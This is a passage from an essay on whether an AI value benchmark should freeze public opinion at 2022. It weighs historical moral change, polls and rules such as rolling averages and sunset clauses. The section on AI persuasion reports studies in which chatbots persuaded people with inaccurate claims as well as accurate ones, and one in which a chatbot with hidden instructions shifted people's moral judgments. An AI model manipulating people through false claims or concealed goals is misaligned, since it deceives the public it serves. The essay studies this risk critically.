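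This is a good argument for fixing a few well-founded principles. It is a much weaker argument for fixing everything the public thought in one year, because that would protect an opinion about gambling as strongly as a ban on torture.

### Could anyone have picked the views that would fall?

If people can predict which views will lose support, a designer could leave those out and freeze the rest. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah offered a method in 2010. According to Appiah, in *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, three signs suggest that a practice is heading for condemnation:

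- People have already heard the arguments against it.
- Its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity and offer no moral argument for it.
- Its supporters avoid learning facts that would trouble them, as people who ate sugar avoided thinking about the slaves who grew it.

His candidates were the prison system, industrial meat production, the isolation of old people in institutions, and the treatment of the environment. Other writers disagreed about how certain each of these was. GOOD's *What's the Present-Day Equivalent of Slavery?* reports that Ezra Klein chose meat and that Matt Yglesias was most certain about meat and least certain about the environment. Big Think's *The March of Moral Progress* quotes a writer on The Economist's blog who suspected that most of us would be surprised by what our grandchildren condemn.

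Religious critics thought the list missed an obvious case. Crisis Magazine's *What's Headed to History's Dustbin* argues that abortion fits all three signs perfectly, and rejects the assumption that history keeps moving upwards. First Things' *Moral Blind Spots* hints at a similar omission. Supporters of abortion rights would reply that the second sign is absent because they do offer a moral argument, about a woman's authority over her own body. So whether a practice shows the signs depends partly on whether the person judging it accepts its defenders' arguments as moral ones.

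Appiah's signs have a mixed record on the cases in the earlier snapshots. Opposition to interracial marriage in 1960 fits the first two. The Virginia judge in the Lovings' case wrote that God had placed the races on separate continents, which is closer to an appeal to nature than to a moral argument. The third sign fits less well, because people could know all about such couples and still disapprove. Smokers' slow acceptance of the lung-cancer evidence looks more like the avoidance Appiah describes. But opponents of same-sex marriage in 2005 made moral arguments, mostly religious ones, as well as appealing to tradition, and they still lost their majority within a decade.

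Fur seems to have been a false alarm, at least so far. By the 1990s, campaigners had argued against it for years, its defenders could hardly call it a necessity, and buyers had good reason not to think about how the animals died. Yet acceptance of fur has barely changed since 2001. Appiah warns that it was hard at the time to tell a movement like abolition, which later generations saw as common sense, from one like Prohibition, which they saw as misguided.

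Some people held the later view early. Most Black Americans approved of interracial marriage in 1968, when most white Americans did not. But a designer would have had to know which dissenters to follow, and the animal activists of 1993 were just as confident that the young would turn against fur. Premise 2 therefore holds in a moderate form. Careful observers could have identified some views that were likely to change, but they would have missed some reversals and listed some views that lasted.

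### Later and better

When we call today's view of interracial marriage better than the view of 1958, we may only be judging the past by today's standard. The public of 1958 would presumably have called the same change a decline. A reader raises this objection in a comment on *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, a LessWrong post about Williams's article, writing that people may look back on 2025 and find catastrophes in it, but "there's no one true reference frame". Williams avoids the dispute by assuming moral realism, the view that there are moral facts which a whole society can get wrong.

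One way to meet the objection is to look for grounds that don't depend on sharing the later view.

Corrected facts are the firmest grounds for faulting an earlier public's views. The 1960 public underestimated the danger of smoking, and many people in 1989 did not know how farmers kept breeding sows. Nobody needs the values of 2026 to see either point. But corrected facts alone cannot settle the marriage cases, because the disagreement there was not mainly about facts.

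The people affected by a value can testify at the time, so their testimony does not depend on later standards. Black Americans in 1968 could say what it meant for the majority to treat marriage to them as a disgrace, and gay couples could say what they lost without legal recognition. Testimony is a weaker ground for judgment where the people affected disagree, as with a handgun ban, which affects both the relatives of shooting victims and people who keep a gun for protection. Animals cannot testify at all. Someone must also decide who counts as affected, since a white parent in 1958 might have claimed to be harmed by a daughter's marriage to a Black man.

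A third ground is whether a view survives scrutiny based on premises its holders accept. Most Americans in 1958 surely believed that adults should normally choose whom they marry, so defenders of bans on interracial marriage needed a reason for the exception. In 1967 the Supreme Court found that the bans had no legitimate purpose independent of racial discrimination. This test cannot resolve every dispute. Both sides of the handgun debate, for example, can argue from widely shared premises about safety and freedom.

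Kenward and Sinclair propose a narrower test, the Minimal Principle of Moral Progress. Values have improved if the change leads people to behave in ways that substantially reduce the risk of catastrophic, large-scale suffering, without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. They offer this as one sufficient sign of progress and accept that there can be others. A change in values that averted a climate disaster would pass, but the test hardly applies to interracial marriage, where the alternative was injustice rather than catastrophe. It also relies on human rights, which are themselves a value that not everyone accepts.

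Together, these grounds support the later view on smoking, interracial marriage and gay relationships, although on the last two they will not convince someone who bases marriage on religious authority. They don't settle which view on handguns is better. If the objector goes further and denies that any moral view is better than another, the values of 2022 have no special authority either, and the freeze loses its justification.

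Premise 5 also doesn't require every change to be an improvement. Suppose that 15 of a snapshot's 100 majority verdicts will reverse, and that a share c of those reversals correct a mistake. Then

mistakes the freeze keeps = 15 × c

mistakes the freeze avoids = 15 × (1 − c)

If every mistake matters equally, the freeze does worse whenever c is above one half. With c at two-thirds, it keeps ten mistakes and avoids five. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether opinion improves more often than it gets worse, and whether that will continue when AI systems help change it.

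### How well AI persuades

Defenders of a freeze at 2022 say that this date differs from the earlier ones because AI systems may produce the changes in public opinion that follow it. If they do, earlier improvements are a poor guide to later changes.

The evidence that AI can change minds is now strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved people 8.2 points further than members of the public did. It also beat the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation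 and could win up to £1,000.

Coaching helped the debaters only a little, but the AI lost its advantage when it had to write messages as short as theirs, and as slowly. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants largely could not tell them apart. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

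Most of the effect then faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. A simple calculation shows what this could mean for a national average:

lasting shift = share of people reached × lasting effect × net direction

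Net direction is the share of conversations pushing one way minus the share pushing the other. If half of all adults had one such conversation, and every AI system pushed the same way, the average rating would move by about 0.5 × 1.9 × 1 ≈ 1 point. But systems may push in different directions, and most people don't have 14-minute political arguments with a chatbot without being paid. People who talk to chatbots every week could, however, receive many smaller pushes, and nobody has yet measured how those add up over several years.

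Political opinions may be easier to move than moral values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on moral values with 53 young adults in Hong Kong, who judged situations such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot with hidden instructions then tried to make their judgments harsher or more lenient. When it pushed for harsher judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale after the conversation and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it pushed for more lenient ones, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0.

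The study's design is a reason for caution. The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so it always pushed towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but ratings in the control condition started near the middle and so had less room to drift. A larger study that chose the direction of the chatbot's argument at random would be more convincing.

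AI can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing real petitions. In the last of the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity, and the AI increased donations by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did. Neither the AI's effect nor the fundraisers' was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

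### Was opinion before 2022 any cleaner?

Outside influence had already shaped the public's views at each of the earlier dates. By 1960, tobacco companies had spent six years sowing doubt about the harms of smoking. The 2005 snapshot came just after campaigns for and against same-sex marriage in more than a dozen states. By 2022, recommender systems had been selecting people's news for years. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues note that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so the effect of AI depends on whether it does better or worse than the persuasion it replaces.

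Persuasion also brought about changes that the three grounds support. Civil rights campaigners wanted to change minds about race, and gay rights campaigners about marriage. A change can be legitimate even if someone caused it deliberately. Its legitimacy depends on how they did it, and on whether people would still endorse their new view if they knew how it had been changed.

The concentration of chatbots in a few companies is a better reason to freeze at 2022 than the purity of earlier opinion. Those companies now supply chatbots to hundreds of millions of people, while earlier persuaders competed through thousands of newspapers, churches and campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies could influence public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If many systems shared a bias, their errors would not cancel out, and a benchmark that followed current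 opinion would feed the bias back into the next systems.

A freeze breaks that loop, but it also shuts out every change after 2022, including those that come from new evidence or from listening to a neighbour. It doesn't stop anyone from using AI to persuade the public, so public values could change while the benchmark stayed the same. A chatbot that argues for the values of 2022 also persuades people, and it has the same ability to fill a conversation with claims. The question is whether another rule could keep out changes caused by manipulation and still allow other changes.

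### Other rules, tried on the past

By manipulation I mean changing people's minds through deception, or through other means that they would reject if they understood them.

A seemingly cautious option is to freeze only near-consensus views, such as those that at least 90% of people share. This would have worked well on most of the cases from 1990 and 2005, because views on gay relationships and same-sex marriage were far from unanimous and would have stayed open. But it would have locked in the 94% disapproval of interracial marriage in 1958, the largest mistake in any of the snapshots. Near-consensus views can still change today, as acceptance of birth control fell from 92% in 2022 to 83% in 2026. The rule would protect frozen views against manipulative campaigns, but it would offer no protection on contested questions, where campaigners have the most to gain.

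A designer who froze only stable views would still have locked in some that later changed. Approval of interracial marriage was 48% in both 1991 and 1994, so it would have passed a three-year stability test, but by 1997 it was 64%. (Changes in how Gallup ran the survey may explain part of the jump.) A longer test would not have solved the problem. From 1973 to 1991, between 70% and 78% of Americans called same-sex relations always wrong, but by 2004 only 57% did.

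Manipulation can also keep opinion stable. Belief that smoking causes lung cancer stayed at around 50% from 1957 to 1963, while the tobacco companies worked to keep the question open. Under the rule, this stability would have counted as a settled public value, even if the companies had caused it. Someone who wanted to remove a view from the benchmark would only need a campaign that moved public opinion, because the view would then no longer count as stable.

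Renewing the whole benchmark every ten years would at least limit how far it falls behind. Starting from 1958, approval of interracial marriage would have risen to 20% at the first renewal and 36% at the second. Same-sex marriage shows how much damage ten years can do. A benchmark set in 2005 would have held support at 37% to 39%, depending on the poll, until 2015, when it was about 60%. Since support first passed 50% in 2011, the benchmark would have given the minority's answer for about four years. In general,

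error just before renewal = yearly change × years between renewals

Support rose by about 2.3 points a year over that decade, so renewing every three years would have cut the largest error to about seven points.

Williams recommends sunset clauses, which are stricter than automatic renewal because a policy lapses unless people who have lived with it choose to keep it. A sunset clause on a benchmark would have given the public of 2015 the chance to reject the 2005 entry on marriage. Designers would still need a fallback for entries that lapse, and a campaigner could try to manipulate the vote.

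A rolling average uses the mean of recent polls instead of a single snapshot. Averaging Gallup's figures of 50% in 2012, 55% in 2014 and 60% in 2015 gives 55% support for same-sex marriage, only five points below the 2015 figure. Averaging also reduces the effect of freezing on an unrepresentative date. Support for legal gay relations was 52% in May 2002, 60% in early May 2003, 48% that July and 52% in May 2005. Those four polls average 53%, whereas a freeze in 2003 could have stored 60% or 48%.

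An imaginary example shows how these rules treat real and manipulated change. Support for a policy starts at 50%. In the first case, it rises by two points a year for good reasons, reaching 68% in year 9. In the second, it stays at 50% until a manipulative campaign lifts it to 60% in year 10, just as the ten-year survey takes place. A year later, support has fallen to 51%, much as the AI's effect faded in the experiments.

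| Rule | Real rise: stored in year 9 (actual support 68%) | Manipulated surge: stored in year 11 (actual support 51%) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze in year 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Renew every ten years | 50% | 60%, until year 20 |
| Average the last five yearly polls | 64% | 52% |
| Use the latest poll | 68% | 51% |

Until the survey in year 10, ten-year renewal misses the real rise just as a freeze does. It is the worst rule for the manipulated surge, which it keeps for nine years after the public has recovered. Manipulators who knew the survey date would also know when to act. The average handles both cases reasonably well, but only because this surge is short. If the campaign continued and support stayed at 60%, the average would reach 60% in year 14, and only the strict freeze would keep the shift out. Recent evidence suggests that the effect of one conversation fades, but it is much less reassuring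 about a chatbot that someone consults every day.

The last rule freezes values but lets factual beliefs change. It works best on smoking, farm animals and climate change, where new evidence could have changed the advice without any change in what people cared about. It fails where the later public changed its values as well as its beliefs. A 1958 freeze of this kind would have kept most of the disapproval of interracial marriage, losing only the part that rested on false beliefs about race.

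This rule protects the stored values from later manipulation, but manipulators could target the system's factual beliefs instead. A system that accepted whatever most people believed would be easy to mislead, given how persuasive inaccurate claims are. Someone would have to choose which experts to trust, as with smoking in 1960.

The five rules can't be used to distinguish a manipulated shift from a justified one, because they all depend on how many people hold a view, how long they have held it or which facts have changed. Researchers would have to investigate how the shift came about. They could check whether heavy users of one chatbot moved further than similar people who don't use it, and whether people who changed their minds would change back on learning that a claim that had persuaded them was false. The 2022 figures would be valuable as a record of opinion before most people had used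 a chatbot, and researchers could compare later opinion with them without treating them as the standard.
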